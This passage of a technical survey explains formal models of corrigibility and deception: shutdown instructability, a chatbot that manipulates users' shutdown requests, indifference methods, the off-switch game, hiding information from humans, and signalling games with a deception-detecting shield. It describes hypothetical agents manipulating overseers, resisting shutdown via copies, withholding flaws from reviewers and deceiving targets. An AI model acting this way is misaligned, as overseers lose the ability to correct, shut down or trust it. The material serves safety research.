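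Because $D_2$ and $S$ are separate nodes, the diagram can represent an agent that tries to comply and fails, perhaps because subagents it created earlier keep running. It can also represent a human who shuts the agent down directly, in which case $H$ affects $S$ whatever the agent decides.

### The chatbot

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. Half of users value the conversation ($L = 1$) and half do not ($L = 0$). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user ($M$), and later chooses whether to keep talking ($O$). Carey's thesis, which includes the same work, gives the equations

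$$H = M \oplus L, \qquad S = O, \qquad U = S(2L - 1).$$

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A user the chatbot does not manipulate therefore asks it to stop exactly when they do not value the conversation, and manipulation reverses the request. The user's utility is 1 if the chatbot keeps talking to someone who values the conversation, −1 if it keeps talking to someone who does not, and 0 if it shuts down.

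The chatbot's reward depends on whether it is still running, so there is a directed path from $M$ through $H$, $O$ and $S$ to the reward. By the path criterion, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the request. The incentive is present only if the chatbot would obey, because a request to stop does not affect the reward of a chatbot that ignores it. Training a system to follow instructions can therefore give it an incentive to manipulate the person who gives them.

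Carey and Everitt draw $H$ as a structure node because they want to analyse the agent's decision problem. The human can then follow any rule, including a foolish one, whereas earlier game models of shutdown assumed a human who chooses rationally or nearly so. The drawback, as with the reviewer, is that the human's rule stays fixed when the agent's policy changes.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

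Carey and Everitt require three properties of a policy π. It is *obedient* if the system certainly shuts down when the request is to shut down:

$$P^\pi(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1.$$

The do-operation forces the request to 0, which tests what the agent would do if a user asked it to shut down. This matters because an agent that talks every user out of asking would never disobey a request in practice.

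The human is *vigilant* if they ask for shutdown whenever, on what they know, continuing is worse than stopping:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \;\Rightarrow\; H = 0.$$

Here $pa^H$ is what the human knows when they decide, and both expectations use the agent's actual policy, including what it will do later. A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. A human who knows little about the agent can still be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, but better information lets them be vigilant with fewer requests.

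An agent could satisfy both conditions and still make itself impossible to turn off, by arranging things so that shutdown would do great harm. A vigilant human would then have no reason to ask. Carey and Everitt therefore add that the agent must be *cautious*, meaning that shutdown leaves the human no worse off than a neutral level of 0:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious, and if the human is vigilant with probability 1 under it. Carey and Everitt prove that any such policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. They do this by grouping the situations the human might be in according to what the human knows.

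- Where continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent shuts down. The human gets exactly what shutdown gives.
- In all the remaining situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping, because otherwise they would belong to the first group.

The policy therefore does at least as well as shutdown in every situation. The human's information comes before the shutdown, so forcing a shutdown does not change how often each situation arises. The policy therefore also does at least as well on average: $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$. By caution, the right-hand side is at least 0.

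In the chatbot example, the *respect-obey* policy does not try to influence the user's decision about shutdown, and does what they ask. It talks to the users who value the conversation and stops for the rest, so the average utility is 1/2. This policy is shutdown instructable.

The *manipulate-invert* policy first reverses the user's request and then does the opposite of the reversed request. The two reversals cancel out, so the user gets the outcome they wanted, and the average utility is again 1/2. By the formal definition, the user is therefore still vigilant. But the policy is not obedient, because a request to shut down makes the chatbot continue.

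### Shutting down without waiting for the request

Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if the system is certain to shut down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, given what the human knows, whether or not the human asks. Such an agent has worked out what the human wants and acts on that. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and a shutdown-aligned policy that is also cautious gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The advantage of shutdown alignment is that nobody has to watch the agent all the time.

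The table compares the two policies with three others for the same chatbot. All five are cautious, because shutting down always gives 0.

| Policy | Average human utility | Obedient | Human vigilant | Shutdown aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone, then obey | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate, then do the opposite | 1/2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate, then obey | −1/2 | Yes | No | No |
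| Leave the user alone, never stop | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Always shut down | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot that manipulates users and then obeys them does the most harm. It never disobeys anyone, but it stops for the users who value the conversation and keeps talking to those who do not. The chatbot that is always off meets every condition but is useless, so the conditions must be combined with an objective that rewards useful work.

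The first two rows differ when the human changes their mind. Alexander Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because such systems do not obstruct them, whatever they turn out to want. Carey and Everitt define a policy as *non-obstructive* over a set of possible changes in the human's utility and behaviour if, after each change, the policy still does at least as well for the human as shutdown would.

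Suppose the user comes to care only about being obeyed. They now get 1 if the chatbot continues when they asked it to, −1 if it continues when they asked it to stop, and 0 if it shuts down. The respect-obey chatbot still averages 1/2. The manipulate-invert chatbot continues only when the user has asked it to stop, so it averages −1/2, which is worse than shutting down.

Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 generalizes the connection. A policy is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance, meaning every change after which a vigilant human is still vigilant. Obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction because the benefit proof applies again after the change. Conversely, if the policy disobeys in even one possible case, the human could have values under which disobedience in that case is extremely bad, and the policy would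 then do worse than shutdown. The same reasoning applies to a lapse in vigilance, which is why the definitions require probability 1.

The theorem does not include caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still count as non-obstructive. It only has to do better than a shutdown that would be disastrous.

Carey and Everitt show that a shutdown-aligned policy must keep the human vigilant and follow the requests that actually arise if it is cautious, does not always shut down, determines whether the system shuts down, and remains suitably uncertain about the human's values. Such an agent cannot work out what the human wants, so it has to let the human say so and then do as asked. The result does not apply to the manipulate-invert chatbot because it can infer the user's values from the reversed request.

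### What an instructable agent may still do

The definition permits some manipulation. An instructable agent can influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions on other matters, as long as letting it continue is worthwhile overall. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would not shut it down, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. The agent might also manipulate the human into being vigilant.

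Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that keeps the human vigilant cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This seems too strong for deception and withholding information. In the earlier example, a reviewer oversees work that is sound 80% of the time. Suppose the reviewer gets 1 when sound work continues, −1 when flawed work continues and 0 when the task stops. If the agent always reports "fine", the reviewer learns nothing from the report, and the expected utility of continuing is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Given what the reviewer knows, continuing is better than stopping, so a reviewer who never stops the task is vigilant. If the agent would also obey a request to stop, the policy is shutdown instructable, although it hides every flaw. Honest reports would raise the reviewer's utility to 0.8. Shutdown instructability guarantees that the human does no worse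 than under shutdown, but not that they get the information they need to do better.

Shutdown instructability is a property of the agent's behaviour. The 2015 account of corrigibility refers partly to what the agent attempts, so it would require a definition of intention. Carey and Everitt prefer a behavioural property because people can test it without access to the agent's internals. Shutdown instructability also depends on the human as well as the agent, so a policy that is instructable with an attentive user may not be with a careless one.

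### Cutting the agent's influence on the request

*Indifference* methods remove the chatbot's reason to manipulate by changing the graph it plans with. They replace the actual request with an imagined one, $h'$, that the first decision, $D_1$, cannot affect. The chatbot's imagined reward then depends on $h'$ and on its response to $h'$. No directed path runs from $D_1$ through the request to the reward, so the chatbot has no instrumental control incentive on the request.

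The main versions differ in which request the agent imagines.

- Under *utility indifference*, the agent makes its first decision as if the human will let it continue.
- Under *causal indifference*, the agent plans for both requests and gives each a weight that its own actions cannot change. This is a path-specific objective that excludes the effect of $D_1$ on $H$.

The difference between utility indifference and causal indifference matters if the chatbot can launch copies of itself that would keep talking after it shut down. A utility-indifferent chatbot has no reason to avoid launching them, because it never plans for a shutdown request. A causally indifferent chatbot also plans for the case where the request comes, and it has a reason not to launch the copies because it expects a penalty if they are still running then.

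Both methods assume that an agent with no interest in the request will leave the human vigilant. Suppose a conversation lasts 10 minutes, and a manipulative style stretches it to 11 but also reverses the user's request. Under either method, the chatbot treats the request as fixed, so the style has no downside for it and adds a minute of conversation. The chatbot manipulates the user and then obeys the reversed request, which gives the user an average utility of −1/2. It has no incentive to influence the request, but corrupts it as a side effect.

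Carey and Everitt give a similar counterexample in which manipulating the human earns a small bonus but sometimes stops them from asking for a shutdown they want. Under both methods, the agent manipulates the human, whose expected utility is −1/4.

Neither method rewards the agent for informing the human. If explaining a plan takes effort and the only benefit is a better-informed request, an indifferent agent will not explain the plan. The same loss occurs when a path-specific objective treats the reviewer's decision as delicate, but it is more serious here because the human's request is the safety measure.

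### Putting vigilance into the objective

Carey and Everitt also propose *constrained optimisation*, in which the agent maximizes its ordinary reward but chooses only among policies that are obedient and cautious and keep the human vigilant. If any such policy exists, the chosen policy is shutdown instructable by definition.

For the chatbot with the 10- and 11-minute conversations, manipulating the user and never stopping would earn 11 minutes on average, and manipulating and then obeying would earn 5.5. The constraints exclude both policies, leaving respect-obey, which earns 5 minutes, and policies that always shut down, which earn nothing. The chatbot therefore obeys without manipulating the user.

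Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility $U$. Carey and Everitt concede that if the designers had $U$, they could train the agent to maximize it and would have much less need for shutdown requests. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the objective, so a method that needs the correct objective is unsatisfactory. Carey and Everitt present the constraints as a target and suggest ways to approach it, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, training an agent to spell out the consequences of its plans, or penalizing actions that are hard to reverse. Nobody has shown that any of these keeps a human vigilant with the certainty that Theorem 14 requires.

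Obeying a shutdown request does not depend on the human's values, but somebody has to define what counts as shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and turning off a system that has handed its work to others may achieve nothing.

### An agent that shares the human's goal

Another approach is the assistance framework from the section on feedback, in which the agent shares the human's goal but has to learn what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this framework to shutdown, treating the human's attempt to switch the agent off as evidence about that goal.

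A robot can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth $U_a$ to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows $U_a$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose the action is worth 5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 4 − 2 = 2. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which gives 4. The robot gains 2 by leaving the switch alone. In general, with a rational human, the gain from waiting over the next best option is

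$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a > 0]\,P(U_a > 0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a < 0]\,P(U_a < 0)\,\}.$$

The value of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting is valuable because the robot learns from the human's choice whether $U_a$ is positive.

The result requires the human's choice to depend on the human's values. If the human instead pressed the switch at random 20% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the example, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as replacing the human's decision node with a chance node. However, the human's choice can carry information about their values without being a decision node. Carey and Everitt's $H$ is a structure node whose function takes the user's values as an input.

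### Where sharing the goal fails

The incentive to wait weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 4 − 6*e* in the example, and the robot waits only if *e* is below 1/3. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 5, waiting is worth 5(1 − *e*), so any chance of error makes bypassing the human better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty waits only for a perfectly rational human. They consider this reasonable in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off.

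The robot's gain from waiting for the human's decision falls towards zero as the robot becomes more certain about what the human values. A robot that is certain but wrong about those values therefore has the least reason to accept correction.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which a shared goal leads to manipulation. The agent can distort the human's report of their preferences and then decode it, much like the manipulate-invert chatbot. This earns slightly more than 2/3 if the agent is right about how the manipulation changes the report. If it is wrong, the human gets −2/3. An agent that leaves the human alone and follows the report gets 2/3 in either case.

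Garber and colleagues, whose work is discussed next, credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the main results of the off-switch game also depend on there being no penalty for asking the human. In the example with the rational human, the robot would act without asking if interrupting the human reduced the payoff by more than 2.

### When each side knows something the other does not

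The human in the original game knows everything the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption but still assume that the two share a payoff, that the human is rational, and that asking does not reduce the payoff. They look for optimal policy pairs, which are the rules for the human and the agent that together give the highest expected payoff.

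In the main example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it gives 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
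|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the human cannot tell which code they are approving. They refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2, so the overall average is 1. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human follows the same rule, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal policy pair.

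In Carey and Everitt's terms, the agent is not obedient, because a request to stop has no effect on legacy code. Yet the agent shares the human's payoff exactly, and the human makes no mistakes. The gain comes from the agent asking, because the human can conclude that the code is modern if they hear from the agent at all.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observation adds no information about the situation to the human's, some optimal pair of policies has the agent always ask. If the human's observation adds none to the agent's, some optimal pair has the agent never ask. Both results hold even if neither the agent nor the human knows the full state of the world.

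Garber and colleagues use a variant of the example to show that deference does not always increase between these cases as the human becomes better informed. The operating system is now 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the agent asks less when the human has more information. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best by always asking, and the human approves only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, the agent does best by running type A code without asking and asking about type B. The human then knows to refuse on version 1.0, the one case that would lose 5, and the average payoff is 4/3. Always asking would give only 7/6.

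A less informed agent may also defer to the human less often. Giving either side more information never lowers the payoff of an optimal pair of policies, but it does not always make the agent defer more.

Communication has similar effects. If the agent can tell the human which type of code it has, the original example has an optimal pair in which the agent always asks, with an average payoff of 2. They can get the same payoff if the human tells the agent the version number and the agent then decides alone. In general, if the agent can communicate everything it observes, there is an optimal pair in which it always defers. If the human can communicate everything they observe, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never defers.

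Expanding or restricting a limited communication channel between the agent and the human can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the agent one additional message changes its optimal behaviour from always asking the human to almost never asking. In other games, reducing what the human can say makes the agent ask less. A designer who opens a narrow channel to encourage deference may therefore reduce it.

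Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the agent's decision to ask and judges only by their own observation. Giving the human more information, or the agent less, can still make the agent ask less often. Giving the human more information can now also lower the payoff, so the agent can have a reason to prefer a human who sees less.

If the shared payoff captures everything the human cares about, this behavior is not a problem, since the agent bypasses the human only when that is better for the human. But Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff may capture only what the human is acting to maximize, and that many payoff functions cannot express more complex preferences. For example, a person might value having the final say even when it leads to slightly worse results. Garber and colleagues also leave open whether situations like their examples are common in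 practice, and their game has only one round.

### Hiding information from a human the agent is helping

Even an agent that shares the human's goal may have a reason to restrict what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if somebody who has the first could produce the second by adding noise or deleting parts, but not the reverse.

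Sharing the human's goal removes some of an agent's reasons to hide things. In one example, an agent installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. If the agent turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5, so the optimal agent reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, where earlier researchers found an incentive to hide error messages. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes.

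An agent with private information may need to interfere with what the human sees in order to act optimally. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and then picks one to install. Only the agent can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. If the agent can affect the human's choice only by removing entries from the list, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions. Every optimal policy pair in this example requires some interference.

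Emmons and colleagues show that the need disappears if the agent can freely tell the human what it knows. But they doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

Whether this counts as withholding information depends on what the human knows about the agent. A human who doesn't know why entries are missing learns less from the shortened list than from the full one, but a human who knows the agent's policy can infer which versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole policies as well as for single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of human and agent policies without policy-level interference.

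That optimal pair may require the human to behave strangely. In another example, a human chooses between two computers for a job, and the agent will later choose one on their behalf. The human cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made the processor. Both machines on offer have ordinary processors, so the human's choice would reveal only the minor preference. The agent can learn the more important preference by making one of the machines look like a graphics machine. It could also learn this without deception if the human followed a code, such as picking the first machine to signal a liking for graphics processors, whichever machine they actually want. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible without prior agreement. If the human simply picks the machine they prefer, the agent can reach the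 optimum only by deceiving them about what they are choosing. The agent doesn't need to deceive the human if both sides can send messages freely.

Human error is another reason for the agent to interfere, even when neither side has private information. Suppose a human must choose between two settings of a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual lists the exact values, and a short summary gives only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that the human picks the better option more reliably when more is at stake, with each option's probability proportional to *e* raised to its expected utility. With only the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4, and the human picks it about 98% of the time, for an average of about 3.93. With the manual, the human picks it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is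 worth 7, for an average of about 3.86. The agent therefore does slightly better by hiding the manual.

The summary helps here because of the model's assumptions about why the human makes mistakes. A human who makes mistakes for other reasons might do better with the manual, so the example shows only that hiding information can be optimal for an agent whose objective is to serve the human's interests.

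Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between products, where only the human can see part of each product's value and only the agent can see another part. The agent can hide a bad product, but then the human can't judge the part that only they can see. The agent's incentive to interfere was stronger when it had more private information.

The paper avoids calling this deception because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with more uncertainty than before. A human who does not know the policy can be misled. In the software example, someone who assumes the shortened list is complete will wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable, and will install a listed version that works.

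## A signaller who misleads its target: deception in causal games

An agent that shares the human's goal may hide something in order to help, while an agent with a different goal may hide it because it gains when somebody acts on a mistake. To analyse the second case, researchers represent the other party as a decision-maker with its own utility, which makes the model a structural causal game. The *signaller* knows something and acts, and the *target* sees the action and responds. An overseer who reads an agent's reports is a target.

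Sahbane and colleagues, whose small signalling games were discussed under path-specific objectives, restate definitions of belief, intention and deception that one of them, Francis Rhys Ward, developed earlier with other researchers. The definitions refer only to how agents behave, so an analyst can apply them to a program without deciding whether it has a mind.

### The war game

The signaller in the main example is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its type, $X$, and chooses whether to defend or retreat ($D^S$). The target sees this choice but not the type, and decides whether to attack ($D^T$). The target earns 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

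Apart from the payoffs, this resembles the reviewer example. Defending is like reporting "fine", and attacking is like stopping the task.

Suppose the target attacks when, and only when, the signaller retreats. The table shows the signaller's utility under each of its four possible policies, both against this rule and against a target that never attacks.

| Signaller's policy | Signaller's average | Signaller's average if the target never attacked | Target's average under its rule |
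|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reversed: retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |

Always defending earns the signaller the most. The honest policy earns 0.1 less because a weak signaller gets 1 for retreating, its preferred action, but is attacked, while one that defends gets 2 for avoiding the attack.

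Policies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each player's policy is a best reply to the others', as in the job-market equilibria. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which gives formal definitions for causal games, describes Nash equilibrium as the typical way to represent rational behaviour with several agents. In the war game, "always defend" and "attack only those who retreat" form a Nash equilibrium. The signaller cannot improve on 2.9. Every signaller defends, so the target learns nothing from seeing one defend, and it earns 0.9 by leaving them all alone but 0.1 by attacking them all. Its rule of attacking those who retreat doesn't lower its payoff, because nobody retreats, but that rule is why weak signallers defend.

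The signaller is not honest in any equilibrium of this game. If it were, the target would do best to attack a signaller that retreats, and a weak signaller would then do better by defending.

The game has at least one other equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats and the target attacks only those who defend. The signaller then averages 2.1, and neither type would gain by defending, because the target would attack. The deterrence game that Vonk and colleagues analyse has eight equilibria. In one, the deterring state's message is informative because it is explicit when the state's capabilities are strong and vague otherwise. Whether a signaller deceives therefore depends on both the game and the equilibrium the players reach.

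### Belief, intention and deception

An agent *believes* a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. The belief is false if φ is false.

An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if the outcome is a sufficient reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. The test is whether the agent would be just as willing to follow the alternative if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

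A signaller *deceives* a target about φ if three conditions hold:

1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes φ, and φ is false.
3. The signaller does not believe φ.

In the war game, φ is "the signaller is strong", and the case to check is a weak signaller that defends.

The intention condition compares always defending with the honest policy. Given the target's actual rule, the signaller earns 2.8 by being honest and 2.9 by always defending. If the target held back whatever the signaller did, the signaller would earn 3.0 by being honest and still 2.9 by defending. It would then switch to honesty, so it defends to stop the target from attacking.

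The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. It does not attack the weak signaller, just as it would not have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was strong. If it had seen that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked.

The signaller would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak. Because it does not respond to its type, it does not believe that it is strong, and all three conditions hold. Sahbane and colleagues give the wrong type at the end of their example, where they write that the signaller does not believe it is weak. The condition is that a weak signaller does not believe it is strong. Both statements are true, because by this test a signaller that always defends believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak.

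### Beliefs that behaviour cannot show

That last result is odd, because the weak signaller can see that it is weak. Under the definition, an agent has a belief only if the belief affects what the agent does, so there is no difference between a signaller that knows the truth and ignores it and one that never found out.

In the plain reviewer example, suppose the agent reports "fine" without looking at the work. When the work is flawed, the reviewer acts as if it were sound. The agent intends this result, since it would be indifferent between reporting "fine" and "problem" if the task were going to continue anyway. It also does not believe that the work is sound. It therefore deceives the reviewer under the definition, even though it does not know whether its report is true.

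*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes broad agreement among definitions on the stricter condition that the deceiver intends to cause a belief it thinks is false. An agent that never checked whether its claim was true would not meet this condition. The looser condition is probably more useful to an overseer, who loses the same information whether the agent lied or failed to check, but it counts careless assurance as deception along with lying.

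Another difficulty is that the target's belief is accurate. A target that knows the signaller always defends can correctly infer a 0.9 chance that the signaller is strong, and it would have held back even without a signal. Its "false belief" consists of acting as if the signaller is strong in the one case in ten where it is weak. The signaller harms the target by withholding information, which lowers the target's average utility from 1.0 under honesty to 0.9. Emmons and colleagues avoided the word "deception" for a similar reason.

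Under this definition, a cautious reviewer can also count as believing something they think is unlikely. Suppose a reviewer gets 1 when sound work continues, −10 when flawed work continues and 0 when the task stops. If 80% of the work is sound and the reports are uninformative, continuing averages 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the reviewer stops every task. They act as they would if they had seen a flaw, and they would have continued if they had seen that the work was sound. By the definition, they believe that the work is flawed, even though they give this only a 20% chance. To infer the reviewer's probabilities, an analyst would have to observe their choices under different stakes.

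### Intention and the instrumental control incentive

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a fuller definition of intention for models with one decision. Suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed $\hat\pi$ instead. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set of variables **Y** for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{\mathbf{Y}_\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}\Big],$$

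and no smaller set would do. The right-hand side is what the alternative policy would earn if the variables in **Y** took the values they have under π, but only in the settings **W**. A setting is one full assignment of values to the background variables.

In the war game, **Y** contains only the target's decision, and **W** contains only the settings in which the signaller is weak, because an honest signaller would also defend when strong. The left-hand side is 2.9, and the right-hand side is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0. The signaller therefore intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak, which is exactly when the target's belief is false.

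The requirement for the smallest set excludes side effects from what an agent intends. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, since he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car is an unintended side effect, because he would light the fire even if something else were going to destroy it.

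This test is similar to the one for an instrumental control incentive, and Ward and colleagues prove that the two share the same path criterion. But an incentive depends on the agent's situation and concerns its optimal policies, whereas intention explains why an agent follows the policy it actually has, and applies to particular outcomes in particular settings. In the war game, a signaller that its designers keep honest has the same incentive to influence the target as one that always defends, but only the second acts on that incentive, by misleading the target when the signaller is weak.

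Intention, like the incentive, does not distinguish good influence from bad. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that earns 1 when a user watches what it shows. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their taste for comedy or drama. The recommender can do equally well by matching the user's taste or by showing addictive content, and under both policies it intends to make the user watch. In the definition of deception, the two conditions about belief must therefore distinguish informing from misleading.

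### Which alternative, and which variables

Ward and colleagues build on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which distinguishes two kinds of intention. An agent intends to *affect* a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good, provided the variable still took the value that the agent's action would give it. An agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of the variable if it intends to affect the variable, considers that value possible, and no other value it considers possible is better for it.

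Ward and colleagues object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its best possible result but is outside its control. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, and not in the ordinary cases where its recommendation is the reason the user watches. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the user to watch in those ordinary cases and not when the user is asleep. They prove that, under their definition, an agent intentionally causes only outcomes that its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world.

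Both definitions depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally and chooses a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics over one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. If the other programme counts as an alternative, he intends to support only schools, because he would switch programmes if the 5 schools were going to get support anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend choosing alternatives by what is normal or expected, and accept that people may disagree about this.

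The choice of comparison policy can change whether an agent counts as deceptive. In the war game, if always defending is compared with always retreating, retreating would earn the signaller 2.1 even if the target never attacked, which is less than the 2.9 from defending. Preventing an attack is therefore not a sufficient reason to prefer defending, so under this comparison the signaller does not intend to prevent an attack and does not count as deceptive.

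The choice of variables also affects which outcomes a model treats as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting a man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable represents both, the person intends the death.

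A similar thing happens in the war game if weak signallers also prefer to defend. Always defending then earns 3.0, while honesty would earn 2.9 even if the target never attacked, so preventing an attack does not fully explain why the signaller defends. If the analyst puts the signaller's whole payoff in a single utility node, the signaller does not intend to prevent an attack. If the analyst instead draws the payoff for the preferred action as a separate utility node, honesty earns 3.0 when both this payoff and the target's decision are fixed, but not when only one of them is. The signaller then intends both outcomes, and so deceives the target, although its behaviour and earnings are the same in both diagrams.

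### Removing the path or checking the policy

Sahbane and colleagues use the definitions to compare two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. One is a path-specific objective, which here removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's and gives the target a fixed policy that does not depend on the signal.

In the war game, this leaves only the payoff for the preferred action, so the signaller learns the honest policy. But if both types preferred to defend, the same training would produce a signaller that always defended, and the target would learn nothing about its type.

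In the second game, the signal affects the signaller's payoff only through the target's bet. A number $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The signaller sees both and sends a number. The target sees the signal and bets on the value of $X$. The signaller gets a payoff when the bet is right, but when $Y$ = 1 it gets a larger one if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2.

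Sahbane and colleagues do not give the exact payoffs, so suppose the signaller earns 1 when the target bets correctly and 2 when $Y$ = 1 and the target makes the wrong bet that the signaller prefers. If the target trusts the signal, an honest signaller earns 1 on average. A signaller that sends the next number up when $Y$ = 1 and is honest otherwise earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 on average. The target still does best to trust the signal, because the signal is right 90% of the time.

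This signaller deceives in a more familiar way than the one in the war game. When $X$ = 0 and $Y$ = 1, it sends 1 and the target bets on 1. It would have sent 2 if it had seen that $X$ was 1, so its signals respond to the true number and it is not acting as if $X$ were 1. By the behavioural test, it therefore believes the truth and conveys something else.

In this game, the agent trained on a path-specific objective learned nothing. The target has to guess, and with the payoffs above, the signaller averages 0.4.

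The other method is *shielding*, in which a monitor checks a policy before the agent may adopt it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that is known to be safe, and call it the reference.
2. Calculate a policy that earns more.
3. Go through every setting of the game and check whether the signaller intends to cause the target's decision (compared with the reference), whether the target believes φ, whether the signaller does not, and whether φ is false.
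4. If all four hold in any setting, reject the new policy. Otherwise, make it the new reference and continue.

| Training method | War game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Deceptive, optimal | Deceptive, optimal |
| Path-specific objective | Honest, best of the honest policies | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Honest, best of the honest policies | Honest, best of the honest policies |

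The shield does better in the second game because it blocks only the deceptive policies, and the signaller can still earn reward by informing the target. It also needs much more information, namely a description of the whole game, the target's policy and the proposition about which the signaller might deceive the target. A shield that checks for false beliefs about the signaller's strength would miss deception about anything else.

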